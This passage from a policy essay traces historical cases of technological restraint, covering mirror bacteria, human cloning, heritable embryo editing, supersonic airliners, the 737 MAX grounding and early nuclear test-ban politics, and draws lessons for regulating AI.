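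The warning has so far produced more statements than rules, and there is no binding international ban. Participants at a 2025 conference marking Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary signed an appeal against creating mirror life. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, while Britain's main research funder only added the subject to its guidance on research that could be misused. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* quotes a biosecurity expert, Paul-Enguerrand Fady, who is disappointed that no immediate moratorium followed. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for government action. According to UNU's summary, the UN brief calls for a global forum to define red lines. In June 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reported that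 scientists were still pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror life, which might one day help inspectors as well as doctors.

Mirror bacteria are a rare case in which people are seeking restraint before the technology exists, and before anyone depends on it or is racing to build it. The scientists who gave the warning gave up their own work and tried to persuade others to do the same, though they could have reasoned that stopping was pointless because somebody would make mirror bacteria eventually. Nobody will know for a decade or more whether they succeeded, and their task is easier than restraining AI, which investors and governments badly want. But if they had assumed they would fail, the few people able to build a mirror cell would have had less reason to stop.

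## Human cloning and edited babies: a technology that was called inevitable

In February 1997, researchers at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. Within two weeks President Clinton banned federal funding for human cloning research, and other governments took similar steps. Many people wrote that these restrictions were futile, and some gave a date by which someone would clone a person, so we can check their predictions.

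### The predictions

In a 2024 essay, Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, collected many of these predictions from old issues of Wired magazine. In 1998 Richard Seed, a physicist and failed biotechnology entrepreneur, said he would clone a human before any government could forbid it. "Cloning is inevitable," he wrote in Wired. "If I don't do it, someone else will." Andy Grove said much the same that year about technology in general. In February 2001, Wired predicted on its cover that someone would clone a human within 12 months. In the article, Brian Alexander followed several people who said they were close to doing it, and a rich man who wanted his dead son back. The president of a cloning company called Infigen told Alexander that somebody had surely done it already, because it was "too bloody easy".

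Nobody has produced a verified human clone in the 25 years since. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious group that believes in visitors from space, said in December 2002 that a cloned baby had been born, but it never let outsiders test the child. Infigen lost a patent dispute in 2003 and shut down.

Karpf calls talk of inevitability a "rhetorical dodge" because it moves the argument from whether people should do something to when they will. He thinks the case for cloning a whole person was never strong, and that supporters found it easier to say it was coming anyway. He compares Seed to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who says someone else will build AGI if his company doesn't.

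In 2001, parents, legislators and investors needed to know what would happen over the next few decades, and the people who called human cloning inevitable were wrong about that period. Their failed forecasts don't refute Bostrom's completion conjecture, which sets no deadline, and someone may still clone a human one day.

### What stood in the way

Seed may have helped bring about the restrictions he wanted to beat. In January 1998, the month his plan made headlines, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that nobody could try to clone a person without its permission. That same month, 19 European countries signed a protocol against human cloning, but they had drafted it before he spoke. The FDA's statement looks more like a response to him, which would make his forecast a small example of Merton's suicidal prophecy.

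The United Nations tried to write a treaty on human cloning but failed. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty banning only the cloning of babies, a practice hardly any government defended. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that it also ban cloning embryos for research, which Britain, China and others wanted to allow. On 8 March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a nonbinding declaration, calling on countries to prohibit all forms of human cloning incompatible with human dignity. The declaration passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain voted against it even though cloning a baby had been a crime there since 2001. The vote therefore overstates how divided governments were about cloning babies.

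Universities had their own controls. In 1998 Wired ran a short story, presented almost as fact, in which biologists at the University of Pennsylvania defy Clinton and secretly clone a girl. Karpf finds these characters implausible because they would have had to lie to the university's ethics board and falsify their annual reports. If anyone found out, the university would have fired the whole team, including tenured professors, and the younger members would never have worked in science again.

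They would also have risked all this for an experiment that would probably fail. Making Dolly took 277 attempts. In each one, the researchers fused an adult cell with an egg whose DNA they had removed. Only 29 of the eggs grew into embryos that they could transfer to ewes, and only one lamb was born. In human in vitro fertilization (IVF), where doctors fertilize eggs in a laboratory, a woman typically provides 10 to 20 eggs at a time, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). At Dolly's success rate, one cloned baby would have required 14 to 28 rounds of egg collection and about a dozen women willing to carry pregnancies that would mostly fail.

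### Restraint or difficulty?

The best evidence that human cloning was technically difficult comes from monkeys. No government had forbidden scientists to clone them, but nobody managed it by Dolly's method until a team in Shanghai announced two baby monkeys in January 2018. The team had put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers. If cloning a close relative of humans took two decades without a ban, a human clone by 2002 was never likely, whatever governments did. Because the Shanghai team succeeded, difficulty explains less of the absence of human clones since 2018.

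Demand was also weak. Alexander himself wrote in 2001 that an infrastructure was emerging for "a market that doesn't quite exist yet". Infertile couples could already use IVF, or donated eggs and sperm. Cloning offered them a child who was one parent's genetic twin, but few people wanted a clone apart from some rich eccentrics and grieving parents. Sandberg gives weak demand as the reason the taboo has lasted.

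Restraint arguably mattered because it stopped people from working through the technical difficulty. Karpf draws on the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who argues that venture capitalists accept risk but not uncertainty. They will back a hundred companies and expect three to succeed, but they won't pay for basic research when nobody can estimate the odds. Governments usually fund that research, so when they withheld money from human cloning, they removed its main source of funds when the work needed it most. And because the technique failed so often, anyone using it needed a large team, many women and years of funding, all of which are hard to hide from an ethics board. Modest restraint was enough because the technology was difficult and few people wanted it.

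Karpf concludes that the public sector has a lot of influence over where science goes, and he applies this to AI. His conclusion is sound for cloning, but the comparison with AI is weak on this point. Private investors already fund frontier AI, so governments could not stop it by withdrawing grants.

### He Jiankui

Editing an embryo turned out to be much easier than cloning one. CRISPR, a gene-editing tool available since 2012, cuts DNA at a chosen place. The cell then repairs the cut, sometimes copying in a new sequence that scientists supply. An embryologist can inject CRISPR into an egg together with the sperm. A change made that early can reach every cell in the body, including eggs or sperm, so the person's descendants may inherit it. Doctors already use CRISPR to treat sickle cell disease, but they edit blood cells, which patients do not pass on to their children.

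In 2015 the Chinese scientist Junjiu Huang published the first attempt to edit human embryos. He used abnormal embryos left over from IVF and destroyed them soon afterwards. MIT Technology Review reports that top Western journals had rejected the paper, partly because they thought it broke ethical rules.

Three years later, in November 2018, He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He closely resembled the rogue scientist Wired had predicted, though he used a different technology. Karpf treats such people as fiction because a real team would have to commit fraud and risk their careers. He Jiankui and two collaborators did both, and USC's *Build-A-Baby* says they forged ethics documents. Karpf is right about a technique that fails hundreds of times, but ethics boards offer much less protection once a small group can succeed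 in a few tries.

A Chinese court found He Jiankui guilty of illegal medical practice, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). China had no specific crime for what he had done, so it created one. Since March 2021, anyone there who implants an edited or cloned human embryo can go to prison for up to seven years. Foong (2025) reports in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* that He is free and editing genes again, without support from the Chinese government.

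He Jiankui's experiment led to a prison sentence and a stricter law, rather than the race that people who think restraint is futile usually expect after a first violation. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov told Nature in June 2019 that he also planned to implant edited embryos, but no births from his plan are known. According to USC, He's experiment is still the only publicly known case in which edited embryos led to births.

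### Seventy-five countries

Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, surveyed the rules of 106 countries and found relevant documents in 96. They separated editing meant to produce a child from editing in a laboratory, where nobody starts a pregnancy. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* gives the first set of counts, and its *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries* the second:

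| Policy in the 96 countries | To produce a child | Laboratory research only |
|---|---|---|
| **Prohibits it** | 75 (5 with possible exceptions) | 23 (4 with exceptions) |
| **Explicitly permits it** | 0 | 11 |
| **No policy, or an unclear one** | 21 | 62 |

Dalhousie University (2020), where two of the four authors worked, said these results contradict claims that international cooperation on the subject is unlikely. The results do show wide agreement, but the documents include guidelines and professional codes as well as laws, and some of those are easy to ignore. When a critic asked how courts might interpret the rules, Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) replied in *Response to Levrier* that they had classified the texts and had not tried to predict how judges would interpret them. Darnovsky and Hasson work for the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing.

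"Cooperation" is probably also the wrong word. Many European countries are bound by a regional treaty, the Oviedo Convention, but there is no global one. Most governments seem to have acted unilaterally, because they or their citizens disapproved. Such restraint is sturdier than a bargain in one respect, because a violation in China gives Germany no reason to repeal its own ban. But it provides little evidence about cases where each side would like to go ahead and holds back only because the other does.

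There was some fear of rivals. Karpf says that Wired's writers in the 1990s raised the possibility that China would take the lead in cloning if America held back. Neither country has pursued cloned babies in almost thirty years, and China jailed the one scientist known to have made edited babies. Neither needed an agreement with the other to show this restraint. A country might have behaved differently if it had expected to gain a smarter population or a stronger army, but nobody could offer it either.

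Since the survey, rules have moved both toward and away from allowing heritable editing. South Africa's 2024 research guidelines included a section that critics read as allowing it. The country's ethics council withdrew the section in 2025, and a national meeting in October 2026 began a wider consultation on whether to permit the practice, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). Japan's parliament passed a law against gene-edited babies on 17 July 2026, as Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026) reports.

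The United States bans edited pregnancies indirectly. For about a decade, Congress's yearly spending bills have included some 100 words that forbid the FDA to consider any clinical study of edited embryos, and nobody may run such a study without the FDA's permission. Congress has to renew the ban every year, so its opponents would only need to keep it out of one year's bill.

### The companies

In 2025 several American startups announced plans to edit embryos, or journalists uncovered such plans. The largest, Preventive, has raised $30 million, the biggest known investment in the field according to an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Its backers include Altman's family office and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Long said on KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies*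 that Preventive's executives had privately claimed to have found an interested couple. The company's founder, Lucas Harrington, denies this and says Preventive will not produce a baby until research shows that doing so is safe.

A second company, Manhattan Genomics, stopped work at the end of 2025 after its founders fell out. One of them, He Jiankui's former partner Cathy Tie, started another company, Origin Genomics, in March 2026. It promises to work only in the United States and under independent ethics review. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that Tie hopes to use state "Right to Try" laws to get around the federal ban.

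On 27 May 2025, three organizations representing gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) asks governments for stronger laws and proposes denying money, academic rewards and equipment to anyone who edits embryos for pregnancies without permission. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out that the call has no legal force. The signatories were giving up little, since they mostly work on treatments for people already born, whereas the biologists before Asilomar stopped their own experiments. The signatories also said they feared that a scandal over edited babies would damage their field.

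Their argument about medical need is still strong. If both parents carry one faulty copy of a gene, and the disease appears only in people with two, each embryo has a one-in-four chance of being affected. A couple with four embryos has only a 1 in 256 chance that all of them are, so doctors can nearly always test the embryos and choose a healthy one. Editing has an advantage over testing only when every embryo will have the disease, for instance because both parents have two faulty copies. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 genetic disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States fit that description. Up to 200 couples in India may be in this position because of one blood disorder, and thousands in sub-Saharan Africa because of sickle cell disease.

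A dozen births a year will not support an industry. Max Berry, the founder of another biotechnology company, told a conference in Berkeley in June 2025 that embryo editing was "only for enhancement", not for curing disease. He said most people in the room wanted smarter babies. Experts doubt that editing could raise intelligence, because so many genes affect it, each only slightly. But if it ever worked, demand could be very large and choosing among a few embryos would be a poor substitute, so the main reason cloning was easy to give up would no longer apply.

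The technical barriers are also falling. In one 2020 study of CRISPR, nearly nine in ten cells had edits in the wrong place. A newer method, used in ordinary body cells, cut unintended insertions and deletions to less than one in 500 edits. In June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported using another precise method on human embryos. The gene-editing researcher Alexis Komor said "the cat's out of the bag" in Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*.

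The hardest remaining problem is that CRISPR may edit some of an embryo's cells and miss others. Doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so they cannot tell whether the rest were edited correctly. Estimates of how long this will take vary. Berry said that with enough money someone could implant an edited embryo within 12 to 24 months, probably abroad. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who now advises Preventive, guessed three to five years, and the organizations behind the moratorium say much more than ten years. Berry's forecast resembles Wired's from 2001, but it is based on a better technique.

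Laboratory research brings edited pregnancies closer even where they are illegal, and most countries have no rule against the research. Patent licensing is another place to intervene. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts licenses the newer editing methods to companies on the condition that they not use them on human embryos, eggs or sperm. This gives the institute limited control over how the methods are used, at least in countries that enforce its patents.

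A company can also go abroad. Long said Preventive was considering the United Arab Emirates, where she said embryo editing is legal. A geneticist told the Center for Health Journalism's *Are designer babies our brave new future?* that an American doctor went to Mexico in 2016 to perform a related procedure, which replaces part of an egg to avoid inherited disease, because the United States does not allow it. The geneticist thought edited babies were inevitable because doctors could likewise do the editing abroad. In October 2026, two bioethicists writing in the medical journal JAMA called for enforceable international rules, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026). Without such rules, a clinic could still operate in a country that is not among the 75 with bans.

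So far scientists' disapproval has filled some of that gap, but it may be weaker than it looks. In an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a reporter who interviewed Tie in March has since written that some scientists privately favor editing embryos but are too timid to say so. They keep quiet partly because they remember what happened to He. Each of them may be overestimating how many colleagues would object. If they came to think that edited babies were coming regardless, more of them might speak up or take a job at one of the companies, and the prediction would then be partly self-fulfilling.

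The Guardian's profile of Tie carries the headline quotation *'There is no way to stop this'* (Kleeman, 2026). Seed said almost the same thing in 1998. He was wrong, but he had little money and a technique that had worked once in 277 attempts, while embryo editing has tens of millions of dollars behind it and has already produced living children.

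## Aviation: safety rules, the supersonic airliner and the grounding of the 737 MAX

Critics of the infeasibility claim often cite aviation, which governments have regulated for a century. Most of that regulation helped airlines grow and was never meant to hold the technology back. But governments have stopped particular aircraft from flying. The United States gave up on building a supersonic airliner in 1971 and banned supersonic flight over land two years later. In March 2019, regulators around the world grounded a new Boeing airliner, the 737 MAX, in about a week.

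### Rules the industry asked for

In the early 1920s Americans needed no federal license to build an aircraft, fly it or sell seats on it. Business people who hoped to profit from carrying mail and passengers feared that crashes would scare customers away, so they pressed the government for safety rules. The *Air Commerce Act* (1926) gave the US secretary of commerce the duty "to foster air commerce", for instance by encouraging cities to build airports. It also required him to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents.

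The first regulations interrupted few people's work. The Federal Aviation Administration's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a short biography of the law's main author, reports that owners, pilots and mechanics who applied on time could keep working while officials considered their applications. Those who did not apply faced a $500 fine. MacCracken, who became the first regulator, offered the first pilot's license to Orville Wright. Wright replied that he no longer flew and did not need a license to prove he had been the first pilot.

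Flights between countries required an international agreement, and 52 countries signed one, the Chicago Convention, in December 1944. It still governs international civil aviation and gives each country full control of the air above its territory. Each country also accepts the others' certificates for aircraft and crews, provided they meet minimum standards set by a UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The Soviet Union stayed out until 1970, but this did little harm to the others. Countries had good reason to join and follow the rules because their airlines wanted to land abroad.

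On 30 June 1956 two airliners that had left Los Angeles three minutes apart collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. They were flying outside the routes that controllers managed, so the pilots still had to spot each other. In the spring of 1958 military jets hit two more airliners. That August President Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act, which created the Federal Aviation Agency, later renamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to write safety rules and manage civil and military traffic together. Like the Atomic Energy Commission, the FAA had to promote the industry it regulated. Congress removed promotion from the FAA's main duties only in 1996, after a crash in Florida killed 110 people.

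### How an airliner gets permission to fly

Nobody may sell tickets on a new kind of airliner until the FAA or its foreign counterparts have approved it. In the United States the process goes roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which covers the design. The FAA decides which rules apply and writes special conditions for any new feature that the rules did not foresee.
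2. The two sides agree how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each rule, whether by calculation, a test on the ground or a test flight.
3. The manufacturer does the tests. The wing must survive one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, for example, and everyone must be able to leave a full cabin within 90 seconds using half the exits. FAA pilots also fly the aircraft.
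4. The FAA issues the type certificate. The factory needs another certificate to build copies, and every finished aircraft needs its own.
5. Once the aircraft is in service, the manufacturer and airlines report faults. If the FAA finds a danger, it can order repairs or ground every aircraft of that type.

Designers must also show that any failure that would destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable, which the FAA takes to mean about one chance in a billion per hour of flight. Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the figure from the reliability of the parts. Suppose a part fails once in 100,000 hours and its backup fails just as often. If the failures are independent, both parts will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours (100,000 × 100,000). The answer is badly wrong if one fault can disable both parts, or if the engineers didn't realize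 the part was critical and gave it no backup.

Flying has become far safer under this system. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, who study aviation risk, calculated how many times passengers boarded a commercial flight anywhere in the world for each one who died in an accident or attack:

| Period | Boardings per death |
|---|---|
| **1968–77** | 350,000 |
| **1978–87** | 750,000 |
| **1988–97** | 1.3 million |
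| **1998–2007** | 2.7 million |
| **2008–17** | 7.9 million |
| **2018–22** | 13.7 million |

Airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and 4.5 billion in 2019. At the 1970s death rate per boarding, 4.5 billion boardings a year would mean almost 13,000 deaths, compared with about 330 at the most recent rate.

Regulation was only part of the reason flying became safer. Jet engines proved more reliable than piston engines, simulators improved pilots' training, and airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes. But some of the improvements spread because governments required them. After an airliner flew into a Virginia mountain in 1974, the FAA made airlines install equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. This history is good evidence that regulation can make a technology safer while its use grows enormously. But it is weak evidence on whether governments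 can halt a technology, since none of these rules was meant to reduce flying.

### Should governments regulate AI like aircraft?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei used the FAA as a model for AI regulation. He proposed in June 2026 that qualified outsiders test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a model's release. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that the proposal went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Amodei's later essays, which call for pacing, go further than the June proposal.

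The aviation model would give governments a power they have used many times, but it depends on knowing what to test. Engineers understand why wings break and can measure the load that breaks them, but nobody can yet calculate the chance that an AI model will escape human control, let alone show that it is below one in a billion. A company can also use a dangerous AI model internally without releasing it, whereas an aircraft can't hurt the public before it flies. Amodei's proposed power to block deployment would not by itself stop a company from training such a model. He accepts that the comparison may not last, because the most powerful systems may resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes and need stricter rules.

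Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would lock in its own dominance. Aviation offers some support for that worry. In 1930, after MacCracken had left the government, he chaired meetings to decide which airlines would carry the mail. Most of the contracts went to three large companies, and smaller ones complained that they had no chance. But those meetings dealt with mail contracts, not safety rules, and the safety rules were useful even though the industry had asked for them.

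### The supersonic race

In June 1963 President Kennedy committed the government to paying for most of the development of a supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that would fly at more than twice the speed of sound. Britain and France were already jointly developing one, Concorde, and the Soviet Union had its own project. Pan Am, the leading American international airline, had just taken options on six Concordes.

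In *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of their 1974 book *Advice and Dissent*, Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel write that the industry and aviation officials saw the SST as the "next inevitable advance in commercial aviation" and feared that foreign companies would take the market. The officials seemed to know that the technology was premature and might damage the environment, but they saw no way out of the competition. Yet the Stanford Research Institute, whose market estimates Kennedy's proposal used, had found "no economic justification for an SST program". Boeing also expected passengers to move to supersonic aircraft, and it gave its new 747 a raised cockpit partly so that the nose could open for cargo once they did.

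An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a loud bang called a sonic boom. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it flies supersonically, over a strip tens of miles wide. If the strip is 50 miles wide, one 2,500-mile flight across the United States exposes an area slightly larger than New Mexico to the boom.

The FAA wanted to know whether people would put up with sonic booms. From 3 February to 30 July 1964, Air Force jets made 1,253 of them over Oklahoma City, usually eight a day starting at seven in the morning. The average boom raised the air pressure by 1.3 pounds per square foot (psf), slightly less than Kennedy's proposal would have allowed an SST in cruise. In the first 14 weeks, 147 windows broke in the city's two tallest buildings. More than 15,000 people complained, and almost 5,000 claimed damages. The government eventually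 paid $218,000, according to Primack and von Hippel.

At the end, 73% of residents surveyed said they could learn to live with eight such booms a day, a majority the FAA emphasized. But the booms came only in the daytime, in a city where many people worked in aviation, and a quarter of residents still could not accept them. The FAA also rejected 94% of the damage claims, which turned Oklahoma's Senator Mike Monroney, an early supporter of the SST, against it.

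The proposed aircraft then became louder. Boeing won the contract with a design whose wings swung back in flight, but the machinery that moved them was too heavy. The FAA accepted a new design that weighed 750,000 pounds, more than twice Kennedy's target, and would make booms of 2 pounds per square foot in cruise and 3.5 while accelerating. An official told the New York Times, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom." The program's director said in 1968 that people would come to accept the boom, as they had accepted the unpleasant effects of other advances.

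### How the campaign won

*The Great Boomdoggle*, a historian's study, traces the opposition to supersonic airliners back to Bo Lundberg, a Swedish aviation expert who campaigned almost alone until 1966. One of his articles reached William Shurcliff, a physicist in Massachusetts who had worked as a liaison to the atomic bomb project during the war. In March 1967 Shurcliff and the Harvard biologist John Edsall founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom.

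Shurcliff ran the league from home in the evenings and at weekends, using a homemade machine to address newsletters to its 4,000 members. He sent maps of the likely "bang zones" to newspapers, which widely reprinted them, and compiled a handbook that sold more than 100,000 copies.

When President Nixon took office in 1969, he ordered two reviews of the SST. One panel concluded that the foreign threat that had motivated the program was not materializing, because Concorde was noisy, had limited range and would probably be expensive to run. Another found that a very high percentage of people would find the sonic booms intolerable. The second review, by outside experts, recommended ending the program. Nixon kept both reviews confidential and continued with the SST that September, because he wanted the United States "to lead the world in air transport". His transportation secretary promised that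 the plane would not fly at supersonic speeds over the country.

The dispute moved to Congress, where a coalition of environmental groups joined the campaign. Opponents now also warned that the exhaust might damage the ozone layer. In March 1971 the House voted 215 to 204 to stop funding the SST, and the Senate followed on 24 March, 51 to 46, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST*. Time's *How the SST Died* reported that 17 Republican senators voted against their own president. The House tried to revive the SST in May, but the Senate removed the $85.3 million for it from the bill, as Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 54* records. The government had spent nearly $1 billion without finishing a prototype.

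### Protest or poor economics?

Concorde's history suggests that the American SST would have failed in any case. Airlines had taken options on 74 Concordes, but only the state airlines of Britain and France bought any. Concorde carried about 100 people and used roughly as much fuel to cross the Atlantic as a 747 carrying four times as many. Pan Am dropped its options in January 1973, two months before the FAA issued its ban on supersonic flight over land and before the oil embargo. Britain and France built 20 Concordes, including prototypes. Commercial flights began in 1976 and ended in 2003.

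However, the protests also affected demand, so this does not quite settle the matter in favor of economics. The FAA had based many of its market forecasts on supersonic flights over land, and airlines could see that Congress and the public would not allow such flights. Nixon's government had already promised in 1969 not to allow them. In Britain, Richard Wiggs led a campaign against Concorde, and Shurcliff's league provided about a third of the campaign's money. The prospect of bans elsewhere made an expensive aircraft even harder to sell.

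Poor economics alone had not stopped the American program either. Officials knew the figures in 1963, and three presidents still supported it for eight years. The protests made it politically easier to reject a bad investment and harder to keep the criticism inside the government. They most likely ended the subsidies years before the market would have ended the aircraft. Protest would probably not have been enough if airlines had badly wanted to buy it. People near airports had complained about ordinary jets for years and won noise limits and quieter engines, but nobody banned the jets.

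Other countries won the race that worried Kennedy and Nixon. The Soviet Union first flew a supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, in December 1968, and Concorde flew two months later. But the Tu-144 carried passengers for only about seven months, and Concorde served a few wealthy travelers on a few routes. American companies kept selling most of the world's airliners. Europe eventually challenged Boeing through Airbus, but with subsonic jets that used less fuel.

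American officials correctly predicted that other countries would build supersonic airliners, but they were wrong to think that the United States would lose much if it did not. It lost almost nothing to foreign supersonic airliners, just as it lost almost nothing to foreign reactors. A rival's determination to continue is therefore not a sufficient reason to race. Anyone who argues for racing on AI because rivals won't stop also has to show that coming second would do serious harm, which is much easier to believe about AI than about supersonic airliners.

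A treaty can bind countries to develop a technology as well as to give one up. The 1962 treaty between Britain and France to build Concorde had no provision for withdrawal, and when a new British government wanted to cancel the project in 1964, it feared that France would sue.

### Lifting the ban

The American ban has lasted more than 53 years, partly because it covers everyone who flies over the country. Foreign companies could build supersonic airliners, but they could not fly them on some of the world's most valuable routes. A government with a large market can therefore limit a technology's value to its rivals without their agreement, unless they can use it profitably at home.

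The FAA left room for the ban to change. In *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency says it aimed in 1973 to protect people from sonic booms, not to forbid speed as such. Researchers could not identify an acceptable boom, and nobody could reliably control one, so the FAA set a speed limit and allowed exceptions for test flights. But the limit applied to quiet supersonic airliners as well as loud ones, which gave companies little reason to develop quiet ones.

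On 6 June 2025, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. In the order, *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight* (2025), he complained that old rules were "ceding leadership to foreign adversaries". No country had operated a supersonic airliner since 2003. He was repeating an argument from 1963, although the earlier race had shown that such leadership was worth little.

The order gave the FAA 180 days, but the agency did not publish a proposal until July 2026. The proposal would replace the speed limit with a sonic boom limit of 0.11 psf at ground level, about a twelfth of the average boom over Oklahoma City. Aircraft can meet this limit by flying high and only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels faster in warm air, and the air near the ground is usually warmer, so the shock waves bend upward and may never reach the surface. The technique does not work at Concorde's speed,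 which was twice the speed of sound.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that the FAA did not want to wait for an ICAO standard, which countries will probably not finish before about 2031. The House passed a bill in March 2026 to force the FAA to act, and a Senate committee approved its own version in July. If the FAA adopts the proposed limit, it will end the ban on speed but keep most of the protection Shurcliff wanted.

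### Eight days in March 2019

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Boeing had put larger engines on its older 737 design, which changed how the aircraft handled, and added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing had not treated a failure of MCAS as potentially catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would quickly recognize the problem and respond. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and all 189 people aboard died.

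The FAA reminded pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. That December the agency's analysts estimated that without a repair the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after takeoff, killing 157.

| March 2019 | What regulators and airlines did |
|---|---|
| **10** | Ethiopian Airlines grounded its four remaining aircraft. |
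| **11** | China ordered its airlines to ground all 96 of theirs by 6 p.m. Indonesia followed nine hours later. The FAA said the MAX was still fit to fly. |
| **12** | Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, India, Britain and the European Union stopped flights. Canada's transport minister said a ban would be premature. |
| **13** | New Zealand, Hong Kong and Brazil stopped flights. Canada then reversed its decision, and the United States followed. |
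| **14–16** | Japan, Taiwan, Mexico, Argentina and others issued their own orders. |
| **18** | By this date none of the world's 387 MAX aircraft was carrying passengers. |

Other countries would normally have followed the FAA, because it had certified the aircraft. Boeing's chief executive called President Trump to assure him it was safe. The FAA said it had no data to justify a grounding, and waited until satellite tracking and evidence from the crash site suggested that the two accidents were alike. Other regulators had already grounded the aircraft because they could see that two new planes had crashed soon after takeoff, less than five months apart.

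Regulators needed no new treaty to ground the 737 MAX, because the Chicago Convention already left each country in control of its own airspace and national laws let regulators ground their own airlines' planes. Each could decide alone in a few hours, and anyone could use a flight-tracking website to check whether airlines were complying. Expectations about what others will do can lead to restraint as well as a race. As more countries grounded the plane, the rest had more reason to follow, since a regulator that still allowed flights would be blamed for a third crash.

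Grounding the MAX also cost each country fairly little, though Boeing's direct costs reached about $20 billion. The MAX made up less than 2% of the world's airliners, and airlines could keep older aircraft in service. No country could gain an advantage by continuing to fly it. Among the countries that grounded it early, China had the most to lose, with a quarter of all the MAX aircraft delivered, but it was also in a trade dispute with the United States and developing a competing airliner. The second accident frightened regulators into acting together, which they had failed to do after the first.

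Investigators later found serious faults in the certification. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the work on its behalf, and Boeing had pressed for approval of the MAX as a version of the existing 737, partly to avoid expensive pilot training. Amodei's proposal would allow private organizations, authorized and inspected by the government, to evaluate AI models. Unlike the Boeing employees, these evaluators would not work for the company whose product they were judging, but they could still depend on its goodwill for business.

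Regulators took much longer to agree that the aircraft was safe again. The FAA lifted its grounding in November 2020, after 20 months, and Europe followed in January 2021. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023. A panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 on 5 January 2024. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day, this time without waiting for other countries.

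## Weapons treaties: the test ban, non-proliferation and the biological weapons ban

Weapons treaties are a harder test of restraint than the grounding of the 737 MAX, and closer to the dispute about AI, because a country might gain a great deal by secretly keeping a weapon its rival has given up. No country could gain much by flying the MAX after others had grounded it. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground, and they kept the agreement. In 1968 they opened a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which most governments have obeyed. In 1972 they banned biological weapons, but the Soviet Union broke the ban on an enormous scale.

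### Fallout

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Scientists expected a yield of 8 megatons, but it was 15, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive ash fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to the death of one of them. A military study in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified documents, found that such a bomb dangerously contaminated about 5,000 square miles. In Japan, 32 million people signed a petition against nuclear weapons (Wittner, introduction to *The Power of Protest*, 2004).

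The Atomic Energy Commission insisted that the tests were harmless, although its own studies had raised doubts about strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout. Strontium-90 settles on grass, cows eat the grass, and children drink the milk. Because strontium behaves chemically like calcium, their bodies build it into bones and teeth. American support for a test ban rose from 20% in 1954 to 63% in 1957. That year the magazine editor Norman Cousins helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, which ran newspaper advertisements calling on every country to stop testing.

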